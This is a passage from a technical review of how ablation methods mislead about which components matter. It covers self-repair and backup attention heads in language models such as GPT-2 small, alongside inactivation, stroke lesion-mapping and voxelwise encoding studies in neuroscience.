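An ablation can also create patterns of activity that no input would produce, and some apparent self-repair may come from the model's behaviour in these unnatural states. How unnatural they are depends partly on what replaces the missing activation. The usual replacements are zero, the component's mean activation, and its activation on another randomly chosen input (resampling).

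All three cause problems when units are correlated. Suppose the two noisy copies from the worked example each have a mean of 3 instead of 0. In the intact system, $X_1$ and $X_2$ stay close together, with an average squared difference of 0.2. The table shows how that difference changes when a researcher replaces $X_1$ and leaves $X_2$ alone.

| Value given to $X_1$ | Average squared difference from $X_2$ |
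|---|---|
| Its own value | 0.2 |
| Its mean | 1.1 |
| Its value on another input | 2.2 |
| Zero | 10.1 |

The mean is a typical value for $X_1$, but it does not match $X_2$ when the signal is strong or weak. Resampling uses only values that $X_1$ really takes, but it makes the mismatch larger because the new value comes from a different input. No constant value for $X_1$ can reduce the difference between $X_1$ and $X_2$ below 1.1, because $X_2$ still varies.

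Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the damage from such replacements into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done by inserting false information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or leave it with a combination it never met in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

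$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X, a),\, M(X))\big]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's output, $M(X, a)$ is its output when the component is set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. The damage from resampling, for example, is an average over many constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

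Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. For the median component, substituting the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as substituting the mean, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as substituting zero. They conclude that most of the damage measured by the older methods is due to spoofing.

In a linear model with squared error, the mean is the best constant replacement, and resampling increases the error twice as much as using the mean, so the first two ratios would be 100% and 50%. The much lower ratios in GPT-2 small reflect the non-linear steps between a component and the model's predictions.

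However, optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem of shared information. In the two-copy decoder, it still gives each unit the fixed-readout score of 0.249. The search for an optimal constant also favours values that later components can best compensate for, so self-repair can lower the score further.

Activation patching with a matched prompt keeps most of the other components consistent with the replacement. But the matched prompt still contains some information about the original, so the removal is incomplete. Many tasks also have no obvious matched prompts. In Li and Janson's comparison, rankings from this method correlated at 0.91 with those from optimal ablation and only 0.59 with those from zero ablation.

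Zero is sometimes a reasonable value to give an ablated unit. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, ablated a random half of the attention neurons in several models. Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 48% when they set the neurons to zero, to 50% with each neuron's mean, and to 51% with its most common value. It fell to between 18% and 27% with values taken from meaningless or computer-generated text. Most of these neurons have values centred on zero, which explains why the three constants did similar damage. For components with other typical values, zero is as arbitrary as any other number, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also points out. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a circuit needed more components to perform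 well when the researchers set everything outside it to zero instead of the mean.

The value that replaces a component's output also affects how much self-repair a researcher sees. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation scale shrank on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed.

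### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In every model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the model's total preference for the correct answer.

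Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on one prompt and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner prompt. Their midpoint is $m$, and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$ is the contrast between them. If a researcher sets the neuron to a value $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's activation. A dose of 0 sets it midway between the two activations, which favours neither answer. Every replacement value corresponds to some dose, but the dose depends on the pair. The table shows this for two pairs, using a neuron whose mean over the whole dataset is 2.1.

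| Value given to the neuron | Dose when $a(x)=3$, $a(x')=1$ | Dose when $a(x)=2.2$, $a(x')=1.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Its own value | +1 | +1 |
| Dataset mean, 2.1 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Value from another prompt, 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Zero | −2 | −10 |

In these examples, setting the neuron to zero reverses and exaggerates its signal instead of removing it. On the partner prompts, where the neuron's own value is the lower of the two, zero gives doses of +2 and +10, which strengthen the original signal. Zeroing can therefore have opposite effects on the two prompts in a pair.

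Ahmad and colleagues then varied the dose deliberately and measured how later parts of the model responded. Their units were directions, each consisting of a neuron or another fixed pattern that a component writes to the residual stream. At each dose, they gave a direction $r$ the activation it would have on the partner prompt and recorded how far the margin for the correct answer fell. This is the direction's contribution, $E_r$. They found that it follows an approximately straight line:

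$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution at dose 0, and the slope $\gamma_r$ describes how the contribution changes with the core's signal. We call a direction a counterweight if its slope is negative, because it opposes the core's signal, and a relay if its slope is positive, because it passes the signal on.

Suppose a counterweight has an intercept of 0.2 and a slope of −0.5. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, it contributes −0.3, so it works against the correct answer. An ablation with a dose of 0 raises its contribution to 0.2, and one with a dose of −1 raises it to 0.7. Two researchers using these different replacement values would report rises of 0.5 and 1.0 for the same direction, and might conclude that one experiment had triggered twice as much self-repair as the other.

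The researchers had chosen the directions from the models' weights alone, looking for those that strongly promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The core could influence 81 of them. Of these, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

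The researchers tested separately whether the response is a straight line, since a reliable slope alone doesn't show this. They fitted lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions measured at +½ and −½. The median prediction error was at most 9% of a direction's range of responses, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is smooth, but the test doses lay between the fitted ones, and a gentle curve might fit equally well. The responses levelled off beyond −1, so the researchers claim the law only for doses between −1 and +1, a range that excludes many zero ablations.

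### Does self-repair have one mechanism?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the coupling behind compensation exists before anything is ablated. In one sense this must be true, since an ablation doesn't change the rest of the network's weights. The more informative claim is that the coupling operates in proportion to the signal, even in the intact model. If a component switched on only after losing most of the signal, its response would stay flat at first and then rise sharply. The fitted lines count against that pattern in these directions.

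The claim fits the earlier findings on erasure well. An anti-erasure neuron is a counterweight whose opposition weakens when its input falls. McGrath and colleagues had likewise found an approximately linear relation between direct effects and compensation. Ahmad and colleagues tested the ten heads that their intervention could reach in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. Seven followed the law, and all of these were counterweights.

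The two studies differ more on normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to it, whereas Rushing and Nanda estimate that it compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect. These percentages have different denominators and come from different interventions. Replacing a head's output with an unrelated one tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, but swapping a neuron's activation for its partner's doesn't necessarily do so. Normalisation could therefore have a substantial effect in the experiment on heads but only a minor one in the experiment on neurons.

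Each token would receive a different dose, which might also explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw between tokens. But it isn't clear how to define the dose for ordinary text, which doesn't come in pairs with opposite answers. Ahmad and colleagues also studied only one task, with a one-word answer, and selected directions connected with truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other directions. Their results make a single form of response plausible for this task, but they don't yet overturn the earlier view that self-repair in general has several mechanisms.

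### Finding backups by ablating twice

If a backup contributes little until another component fails, a researcher can look for it by causing that failure. Gong and colleagues developed this idea in July 2026 as conditional co-ablation. The researcher first chooses a primary set, such as the three name movers. The method then ablates each remaining head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set removed, and compares the effects:

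$$\text{growth of } u = V(d_{\text{removed}}) - V(d_{\text{intact}})$$

Here $d_{\text{intact}}$ is the change in all the logits when $u$ alone is ablated, and $d_{\text{removed}}$ is the change when $u$ is ablated after the primary set. The function $V$ measures the size of a change as its variance across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its probability in the intact model. It ignores any amount added equally to every logit, since that doesn't change the predictions. A head whose effect is the same size in both states scores zero, however large that effect is, while a backup head scores highly because its effect grows once the primary set is ablated.

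Gong and colleagues prove that scoring each head separately in the intact model can fail completely. A version of their example has an output of

$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

where $q$ is 1 if the primary set works and 0 if it is missing, and $b$ is the activation of a backup, normally 1. A third unit, $n$, also has an activation of 1 but no connection to the output. In the intact model, ablating either $b$ or $n$ changes nothing. The gradient doesn't help, because the output's sensitivity to $b$ is $1-q$, which is zero. The backup and the irrelevant unit therefore have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect. Once the primary set is gone, the output is simply $b$, and ablating the backup removes it entirely. When the values are 0 or 1, this formula is another way to write the "or" gate.

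To test the method, they treated the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small as the correct answers among 141 heads. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5.

| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
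| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with matched but wrong primary sets | about 0.40 |

The third row shows why the method needs both measurements. Many heads have large effects after the name movers are removed, but some had equally large effects before.

The researchers used the wrong primary sets to test whether any disturbance of similar size would reveal the backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets ranked the backups slightly worse than chance, so the AUC of 0.941 depends on removing the right heads. It depends much less on the replacement value, since the AUC was between 0.94 and 0.97 whether the replacement was zero, the mean, resampled values or random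 noise of matching size. Holding normalisation fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, which rules out normalisation as the source of the result.

A ranking with a high AUC can still have many errors at the top. Only four of the eight documented backups were in the method's top eight, and six were in its top 20. Some of the other heads may be backups that earlier work missed. In one test, the researchers removed the name movers and fixed the selected heads' outputs at their values in the intact model, so those heads could not respond. This lowered the margin by 0.90 when the selected heads were the method's top eight and by 0.57 when they were the documented backups.

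Some intact-model measurements do better than the table suggests. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how strongly the size of their output correlated with that of the name movers, without ablating anything, and reached an AUC of 0.93. This is consistent with their proof, which concerns scores that consider each head separately. Correlation did well partly because it favoured late layers, where all the backups are. Among heads in the last three layers, its AUC was only 0.78, compared with 0.91 for conditional co-ablation. Correlation can therefore find candidates with little computation, but it can't show which of them compensate.

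The experiments also suggest that real backups are less dormant than the one in the proof. When the researchers removed the name movers' output in steps of 25%, the size of the backups' output rose from 1.000 to 1.038, 1.077, 1.114 and 1.150 times its intact value. These increases are almost equal, as the dose law would predict, although averaging over eight heads could hide a threshold in any one of them.

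Evidence from other circuits is weaker. Conditional scores correlated positively with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests involving four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads chosen by the method improved an incomplete circuit more than adding random heads. The chosen heads did better than the next heads of the type already in the circuit in only five of those models.

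Testing all 141 candidates takes 283 ablation runs, far fewer than testing every combination of heads. The method needs so few runs because the researcher supplies the primary set, but mistakes in that set make the results worse. Adding one unrelated head to the name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. In an unfamiliar circuit, the researcher would first have to find the primary heads, perhaps by ablating heads one at a time, which gives results distorted by self-repair. A primary set chosen by noising, for example, would omit the name mover that noising ranks near the bottom, and the researcher might not notice without a list of known backups to check against.

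## Lesions and inactivation in brains

In a language model, a researcher can ablate any set of components and rerun the same prompt with every other weight unchanged. Researchers have much less control over brains. They can usually silence only one or two areas, they record from only a small sample of the neurons there, and the animal keeps learning. In stroke patients, they can't even choose where the damage is.

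Correlated activity and correlated damage both make it hard to tell which brain area is responsible for a behaviour. Neurons in different areas share random fluctuations, so an area's activity can predict an animal's choices even if the area doesn't contribute to them. Strokes tend to damage neighbouring areas together, so damage to one area can look like the cause of a deficit that came from damage to another.

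### How an unused neuron can predict a choice

Suppose a monkey sees the same ambiguous stimulus many times and answers "left" on some trials and "right" on others. If a neuron tends to fire more before one of the answers, its activity predicts the choice, although the stimulus never changed. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, measure this with the choice correlation, which is the correlation between a neuron's response $r_k$ and the animal's estimate $\hat s$ of a fixed stimulus $s$. If the brain forms its estimate as a weighted sum of responses, then

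$$C_k = \mathrm{Corr}(r_k, \hat s \,|\, s) = \frac{(\Sigma w)_k}{\sigma_k \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}$$

Here $w$ contains the weights the brain gives to the neurons, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of their noise, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of neuron $k$'s noise. The numerator includes the weights of all the neurons whose noise correlates with neuron $k$'s, so a neuron with a weight of zero can still have a high choice correlation. For example, if two neurons' noise has a correlation of 0.6 and the brain reads only the first neuron, their choice correlations are 1 and 0.6. Real values are much lower because many neurons contribute to a decision.

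Only shared noise has this effect. The two noisy copies in the worked example share a signal but have independent noise, so their activity is uncorrelated when the stimulus is fixed. A copy that the brain ignored would therefore have a choice correlation of zero.

If the brain weights all its neurons optimally, the formula becomes much simpler:

$$C_k = \frac{\vartheta}{\vartheta_k}$$

The animal's threshold $\vartheta$ is the smallest stimulus difference it can judge correctly 68% of the time, and $\vartheta_k$ is the threshold for an observer who sees only neuron $k$'s activity. A neuron with a threshold ten times the animal's should therefore have a choice correlation of 0.1. Researchers can test this prediction one neuron at a time, without measuring the noise correlations.

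### Two explanations for one inactivation result

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues applied this theory to a puzzle about how monkeys judge which way they are moving. The monkeys sat on a motion platform in front of a screen and reported whether they were heading left or right of straight ahead. They felt the platform move, saw moving dots that simulated the motion, or both. The researchers reanalysed recordings from 129 neurons in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd) and 88 in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP).

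Individual neurons in MSTd and VIP were about equally sensitive to heading, but those in VIP predicted the monkeys' choices better. When the monkeys relied on the platform's motion, choice correlations in MSTd were 1.11 times the value predicted by optimal decoding, a ratio not significantly different from 1. In VIP they were 2.37 times the predicted value.

In earlier experiments with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, silencing MSTd made the monkeys' judgements worse but silencing VIP had no significant effect, although the recordings might suggest that VIP matters more. Most of the recordings and inactivations came from different monkeys, so the team also recorded from VIP in one more animal and injected muscimol where neurons had strongly predicted its choices. Again, they found no significant impairment.

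To explain both results, the researchers treated the brain's estimate as a combination of one estimate from each area:

$$\hat s = a_M \hat s_M + a_V \hat s_V, \qquad a_M + a_V = 1$$

The variance of the combined estimate, which is the square of the animal's threshold, is

$$\vartheta^2 = a_M^2\,\varepsilon_{MM} + a_V^2\,\varepsilon_{VV} + 2a_M a_V\,\varepsilon_{MV}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{MM}$ and $\varepsilon_{VV}$ are the noise variances of the two estimates, and $\varepsilon_{MV}$ is their covariance. Silencing one area gives the other a weight of 1, so the readout adjusts enough to keep the animal's answers unbiased. Nobody had measured the noise correlations between the two areas, and the inferred weights depended on what the researchers assumed about the noise.

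The first model extrapolates from noise correlations between pairs of neurons within each area. It has variances of 15 for MSTd and 45 for VIP, with no covariance between the two areas, and the brain weights VIP slightly more than MSTd. The table shows the resulting error variances.

| Condition | Weight on MSTd | Weight on VIP | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact brain, inferred weights | 0.44 | 0.56 | 16.9 |
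| VIP silenced | 1 | 0 | 15.0 |
| MSTd silenced | 0 | 1 | 45.0 |
| Best possible weights | 0.75 | 0.25 | 11.3 |

Silencing VIP hardly changes performance, even though VIP supplies more than half of the estimate. The brain loses useful information from VIP but also stops giving too much weight to VIP's noisy signals, and the two effects nearly cancel.

The second model adds noise that both areas inherit from their inputs. This noise looks exactly like a change in heading, so averaging over more neurons cannot remove it. The variances are now 5 for MSTd and 38 for VIP, with a covariance of 10. In this model the brain relies mostly on MSTd, so silencing VIP changes little. VIP predicts choices because its noise is correlated with the noise in MSTd. Even if the brain ignored VIP, VIP's choice correlations would be $\varepsilon_{MV}/\varepsilon_{MM} = 10/5 = 2$ times the optimal prediction, not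 far from the measured 2.37.

| | No shared noise between areas | Shared noise that limits information |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred ratio of MSTd's weight to VIP's | 0.8 | 14 |
| Best ratio | 2.8 | 9 |
| Share of the available information the brain uses | Under 1% with 1,000 neurons | About 80% |
| Predicted effect of partly silencing VIP | Judgements improve, then worsen | Almost none |
| Predicted choice correlations in MSTd after silencing VIP | 2.2 times as high | About the same |

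Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues consider the second model much more likely. The first implies that the brain discards nearly all the information in these areas, which is hard to reconcile with trained animals no longer improving after a few weeks. It also fails if the two areas share even a little noise, because it would then predict that silencing VIP improves performance. But the first model predicted the pattern of inactivation effects from neural recordings, whereas the second used the thresholds after inactivation to estimate its noise. The second model also implies that VIP gets too little weight, but this is uncertain because the ranges for its inferred and best ratios overlap (14 ± 7 and 9 ± 4).

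Stimulation provides some further evidence that the brain gives VIP little weight when judging heading. According to the review *Vestibular System and Self-Motion*, weak electrical currents in MSTd alter monkeys' heading judgements, but currents in VIP do not. However, *A Causal Role of Area hMST for Self-Motion Perception in Humans* describes VIP's causal role as unresolved, because an earlier study supported it and a later one challenged it.

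### Choice signals that remain after neurons fall silent

Choice-related activity can also feed back from areas that make the decision to areas that process the stimulus. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues argue that feedback cannot explain VIP's high choice correlations, because pure feedback would move them towards the optimal prediction, and they are twice that level. Feedback could still account for choice signals elsewhere.

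*Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (Hou, Laamerad and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recording while local neurons were silenced. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots during recordings from visual area MT, and two others matched shapes during recordings from visual area V4. Muscimol stopped the neurons near the electrodes from firing and impaired the monkeys' performance. The electrodes could still detect local field potentials, slower voltage changes that partly reflect the input an area receives from elsewhere.

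Choice probability, which is 0.5 when a signal has no relation to the choice, fell from 0.521 before the injection to 0.501 afterwards for fluctuations at 70–150 cycles per second. For those at 30–70 cycles per second, it fell only from 0.526 to 0.521. There were no local spikes after the injection, so the signal that remained in the lower band can't have influenced the choice through them. It must have come from elsewhere, even though both areas contribute to these tasks.

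Hou and colleagues interpret the signal that disappeared as a causal contribution to the decision. That is plausible, but activity in the higher band closely follows local spiking, so its choice signal might vanish whether or not other areas used those spikes. They found that a decoder could identify the stimulus from this band about as well after the injection as before, so a loss of stimulus information probably doesn't fully explain why the choice signal disappeared.

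### When strokes damage neighbouring areas together

In human patients, the most popular approach to lesion mapping is voxel by voxel, according to *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*. Researchers align the patients' brain scans and, for every voxel, compare patients who have damage there with patients who don't. If a deficit such as a language problem is significantly more common in patients with damage to a voxel, they mark that voxel as critical.

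The method scores each voxel separately, and it can mislead even when the brain has no redundancy. Suppose damage to either half of an area A, A1 or A2, abolishes a function. A neighbouring area B has nothing to do with the function but lies on the same blood vessel.

| Damaged areas | Patients | Deficit |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and B | 20 | Yes |
| A2 and B | 20 | Yes |
| B only | 10 | No |
| Other areas | 60 | No |

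The deficit appears in 80% of patients with damage to B and in none of those without B damage. It appears in all patients with damage to A1, but also in 22% of those without A1 damage. The correlation between damage and the deficit is 0.83 for B and 0.62 for each of A1 and A2, so the map wrongly peaks at B.

A model that includes all three areas can find the right answer, because damage to A1 or A2 predicts the deficit perfectly and damage to B adds nothing to the prediction. But this depends on the ten patients with damage to B only. Without them, B is damaged exactly when A1 or A2 is, and no analysis can determine whether A or B is critical. *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* points out that voxels that strokes always damage together are impossible to separate.

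Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how far this shifts the results in practice. They used scans from 581 people with acute strokes and simulated the deficits, so that they knew the correct location. For each of 90,469 voxels, they assigned the deficit to every patient with damage there, ran the standard analysis, and measured the distance from that voxel to the centre of the significant region.

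The displacement averaged 15.7 mm, with a standard deviation of 9.15 mm, which is far enough to place a function in a different lobe. It followed the blood vessels, typically towards the middle cerebral artery and its branches or from the cortex into the white matter beneath it. Adding patients would not remove this error, because their strokes would follow the same vessels.

A single critical voxel is unrealistic, so Mah and colleagues repeated the simulation with Brodmann areas, the numbered regions of a standard map of the cortex. Damage to at least a fifth of an area caused the deficit in 90% of cases. The average displacement was 15.9 mm, or 15.2 mm when they used the most significant voxel instead of the centre of the region. *Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour* reports similar distances, and smaller ones when the simulated critical region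 matches the territory of a blood vessel.

These errors may have affected a dispute over which brain damage causes visuospatial neglect, a condition in which people fail to notice things on one side. Some evidence linked neglect to Brodmann areas 39 and 44, in the parietal and frontal lobes, but another lesion study placed it in the superior temporal gyrus. When Mah and colleagues simulated a deficit caused by damage to either area 39 or area 44, the standard analysis put the critical site in the superior temporal gyrus. A linear decoder trained on all the voxels together had its largest weights in the two correct areas. The temporal result could therefore be an artefact, though the simulation doesn't prove that damage to areas 39 and 44 causes neglect.

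Nachev (2014) argues in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis* that such methods are needed mainly because of the structure of the lesions, and less because brain functions depend on networks of areas. Even a function with a single location can appear in the wrong place if the damage around it is correlated.

### Testing lesion methods against known answers

In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) used the same 581 patients for a broader comparison. They divided the brain into 41 Brodmann areas, chose one or two as the cause of an invented deficit, and tested whether four methods could find those areas.

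Two methods scored each area alone, by correlating its damage with performance or by comparing patients with and without damage there. The other two used all the areas together. One computed a leave-one-out score with a refitted model, and the other estimated Shapley values from predicted performance under many combinations of damage. The table shows accuracy, the percentage of areas that each method correctly classified as critical or not.

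| Simulated deficit | Correlation | Group comparison | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critical area | 33 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| Two areas, deficit if either is damaged | 22 | 35 | 100 | 100 |
| Two areas, deficit only if both are damaged | 39 | 47 | 98 | 93 |
| Two areas, deficit grows with their average damage | 19 | 33 | 52 | 64 |
| The same, for areas 39 and 44 | 22 | 29 | 26 | 33 |

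The third row is the redundant case, in which either area is enough for normal performance. The leave-one-out score does well here, unlike in the two-copy decoder, because the model's inputs are not copies of each other. The areas duplicate each other's function, but a patient can have damage to one and not the other. A deficit occurs only when both are damaged, so dropping either area from the model makes its predictions worse. Some strokes damage both areas, so the data include joint ablations, which experiments on single units lack.

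Accuracy can mislead in this comparison because only two of the 41 areas were critical. A method that flagged no areas would score 95%, above the 93% for Shapley values in the redundant case. The Shapley method found both critical areas every time and lost accuracy only by wrongly flagging 8% of the other areas. The correlation method wrongly flagged 63% of them.

Zavaglia and colleagues also call the deficits in the fourth row "redundant", but each area contributes separately to an average, so neither can replace the other. The better methods do much worse on these graded deficits, and for areas 39 and 44 all four methods have accuracies between 22% and 33%. Accuracy is a strict measure here because even a tiny score for a wrong area counts as a false alarm. In the last row, wrong areas received 10% of the total credit with leave-one-out and 20% with Shapley values, compared with about 90%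 for the two methods that score each area separately.

The results for noisy data are less clear. When the researchers made the redundant deficit random in 10% of cases, leave-one-out reached 100% accuracy but assigned 95% of the credit to the wrong areas. These figures are hard to reconcile. The researchers also trained some models in several ways and kept the version with the highest accuracy. If accuracy here means agreement with the known answer, the comparison favours the more complex methods, because a researcher with real patients couldn't select a version that way.

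Sperber and Umarova (2024), in *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, tested whether success in simulations carries over to real deficits. They randomly drew 120 of 180 patients 100 times, each time using lasso to select the regions that predicted a deficit. When they simulated a deficit that depended on one region, lasso found that region almost perfectly. But with the patients' real scores for attention and for copying or constructing shapes, the selected regions varied drastically between draws.

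The small sample, noisy tests and deficits that depend on many regions could all help explain this instability. Correlated damage is another likely cause, since lasso may select almost arbitrarily between predictors that are nearly identical. Sperber and Umarova note that a few dozen underlying patterns can account for almost all the variation in damage across more than 900,000 voxels. They conclude that analysing all regions together is an improvement but doesn't establish which damage caused the deficit.

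### Recovery after damage

Even a well-placed lesion can have a small effect because the brain adapts. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, observed this after silencing the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) on one side of the brain in four monkeys. Neurons in this area respond more strongly as evidence for a choice builds up. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. All four answered by looking at a target on the left or right.

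At first, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. In most sessions, this bias faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500, although recordings showed that the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from session to session. The fourth monkey received a different treatment, with doses that varied between sessions, and showed no clear change across sessions.

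The recovery was specific to the task. When the researchers offered two of the monkeys treats on both sides at the end of the experiment, the monkeys still strongly preferred the side that the inactivation had not affected.

These results may explain why two earlier studies found little or no effect of silencing LIP. Jeurissen and colleagues silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue and analysed the first trials separately. Averaging over a whole session can hide a large early effect. If a bias declines steadily to zero over the first 500 trials of a 1,000-trial session, the session average is a quarter of the initial bias.

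The change resembles refitting a readout, but it happens during the experiment, so the effect depends on when the experimenter measures it. Unlike self-repair within a single run of a language model, it can also involve learning from errors.

Imaging gives some clues about where the compensation occurs. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes an experiment by Wilke and colleagues in which monkeys with one LIP silenced sometimes chose a target on the affected side despite their bias. On those trials, several frontal, parietal and temporal areas in both hemispheres were more active. This extra activity might support the choice or only accompany it. Conditional co-ablation could help determine which, with LIP as the primary set and one of these areas as the candidate backup.

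In patients, the timing of the test matters for the same reason. A deficit seen a day after a stroke may disappear within months, although the damaged tissue never recovers. The simulations by Zavaglia and colleagues represented recovery as random noise that spared some patients with damage a deficit. Real recovery is unlikely to be random, because it probably depends on which other areas survived. A stroke may destroy both an area and its backup if they share a blood supply. Patients whose backup is intact will make the damaged area look less important than it was before the stroke.

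A large deficit can also be misleading. Jeurissen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that silencing an area can impair behaviour even if the area isn't responsible for it. This may happen because silencing the area disturbs a connected area that normally receives input from it, just as a badly chosen replacement value can disturb later layers of a network.

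## Scoring each unit alone, given the others, or as if independent

A decoder weight or an ablation score depends on which other units are present, so two researchers can score the same unit differently without either making a mistake. One remedy is to decide in advance how to credit the signal that several units share. Researchers can give every unit full credit for the shared signal, credit each unit only for what no other unit supplies, or estimate how much the output would depend on a unit if its activity varied independently of the rest.

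### Fitting a separate model to each voxel

In a decoder, voxels compete for weight because they are all inputs to the same model. An encoding model makes the voxel the output instead. Gallant Lab's *Voxelwise modeling framework*, a neuroscience laboratory's guide to the method, explains how this works. Volunteers watch a film or perform a task in the scanner, and researchers describe each moment of it with a list of features, such as the amount of motion in each part of the screen or the kinds of object in view. They then fit a separate regression for every voxel $v$:

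$$\hat r_v(t) = \sum_k \sum_d b_{vkd}\, f_k(t-d)$$

Here $f_k(t-d)$ is the value of feature $k$ $d$ time steps before the scan, and $b_{vkd}$ is its weight. The regression includes several delays because blood flow lags behind neural activity, and the lag can differ between voxels. Researchers use ridge regression to limit the weights, and they test the predictions on recordings not used in the fitting. If the predictions succeed, they conclude that the voxel's activity represents some of the information in the features.

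In the model with two noisy copies, an encoding model that predicts $X_1$ from the signal explains 0.909 of the variance in $X_1$. A decoder that uses $X_1$ alone explains the same share of the signal's variance, because both shares equal the squared correlation between $X_1$ and the signal. $X_2$ also scores 0.909, as would each of ten copies. The voxel that records only noise scores zero, although a decoder gives it a large weight.

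Researchers often divide the score by a noise ceiling, the highest score any model could reach. They estimate it by repeating a stimulus and measuring how much of the voxel's variance recurs. This division can hide differences between copies. In the example with the noisier duplicate, the original unit scores 0.909 and the duplicate 0.833, but these are also their noise ceilings, so both score 1 after the division. The adjusted score measures how well the features explain a voxel's response to the stimulus, so a very noisy voxel can score as high as a clean one.

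Credit can still be ambiguous among features when each voxel is fitted separately. Gallant Lab uses the regression weights to judge which features matter to a voxel. If faces and clothing usually appear in the same photographs, the regression divides the weight between them, and that split is as uncertain as the split between near-identical voxels in a decoder. The lab also uses a form of ridge regression with a separate penalty for each group of features, which tends to give redundant groups little or no weight.

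### Testing one voxel's preferences by editing pictures

In *Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Encoding Reveals Fine-Grained Functional Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex*, Grosbard, Geva and Yovel (2026) chose encoding models because voxels carry redundant information. They argue that decoders that reconstruct pictures from brain activity can identify only what groups of voxels contribute together. They used scans of four people who had each seen 10,000 photographs three times, and selected 83,071 voxels in the visual cortex with a noise ceiling of at least 0.4. Their encoding model explained 30% of a voxel's variance on average, or 54% after adjusting for the noise ceiling.

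The model receives each photograph as 576 small patches. For each voxel and photograph, the researchers ranked the patches by their contribution to the predicted response. They translated the top 50 into words, and a language model turned the words into a short description of what drives the voxel. Then they tested the description with an image-editing program. Removing the described content from pictures the voxel preferred lowered its predicted response, and adding the content to other pictures raised it. Adding content from the top patches reproduced the response to a preferred picture more closely than adding content from random patches.

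The researchers also combined each voxel's descriptions into a general profile. Profiles differed even within the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces. One voxel's profile emphasised uniforms, another's hair and glasses, and a third's close-up animal faces.

The top patches don't contain everything that drives the predictions. Replacing them with an average patch reduced the explained variance by 27%, but the model predicted responses better from a random selection of patches than from the top-ranked ones alone. Grosbard and colleagues suggest that random patches give a coarse impression of the whole picture. The voxels are also only partly separate in this model. It doesn't use one voxel's activity to predict another's, but all voxels share an attention layer, and each has only its own list of descriptive numbers and final set of weights. A strict test of a single-voxel profile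 would involve editing a picture to match the profile and checking that this voxel's response rises more than its neighbours'.

All the responses to edited pictures were predictions. Grosbard and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is causal for the model but correlational for the brain, and that new scans would have to confirm the profiles. Even those scans would not show which voxels the rest of the brain uses. An edit that raises the signal by 1 raises both $X_1$ and $X_2$ by 1, whether or not anything uses them. The cat detector with no connection to the output would pass the same test as the two that trigger the report. Giving every copy full credit is therefore appropriate for a map of where stimulus information arrives, but such a map can't show where a later area gets its information.

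### Shuffling only what the other units cannot predict

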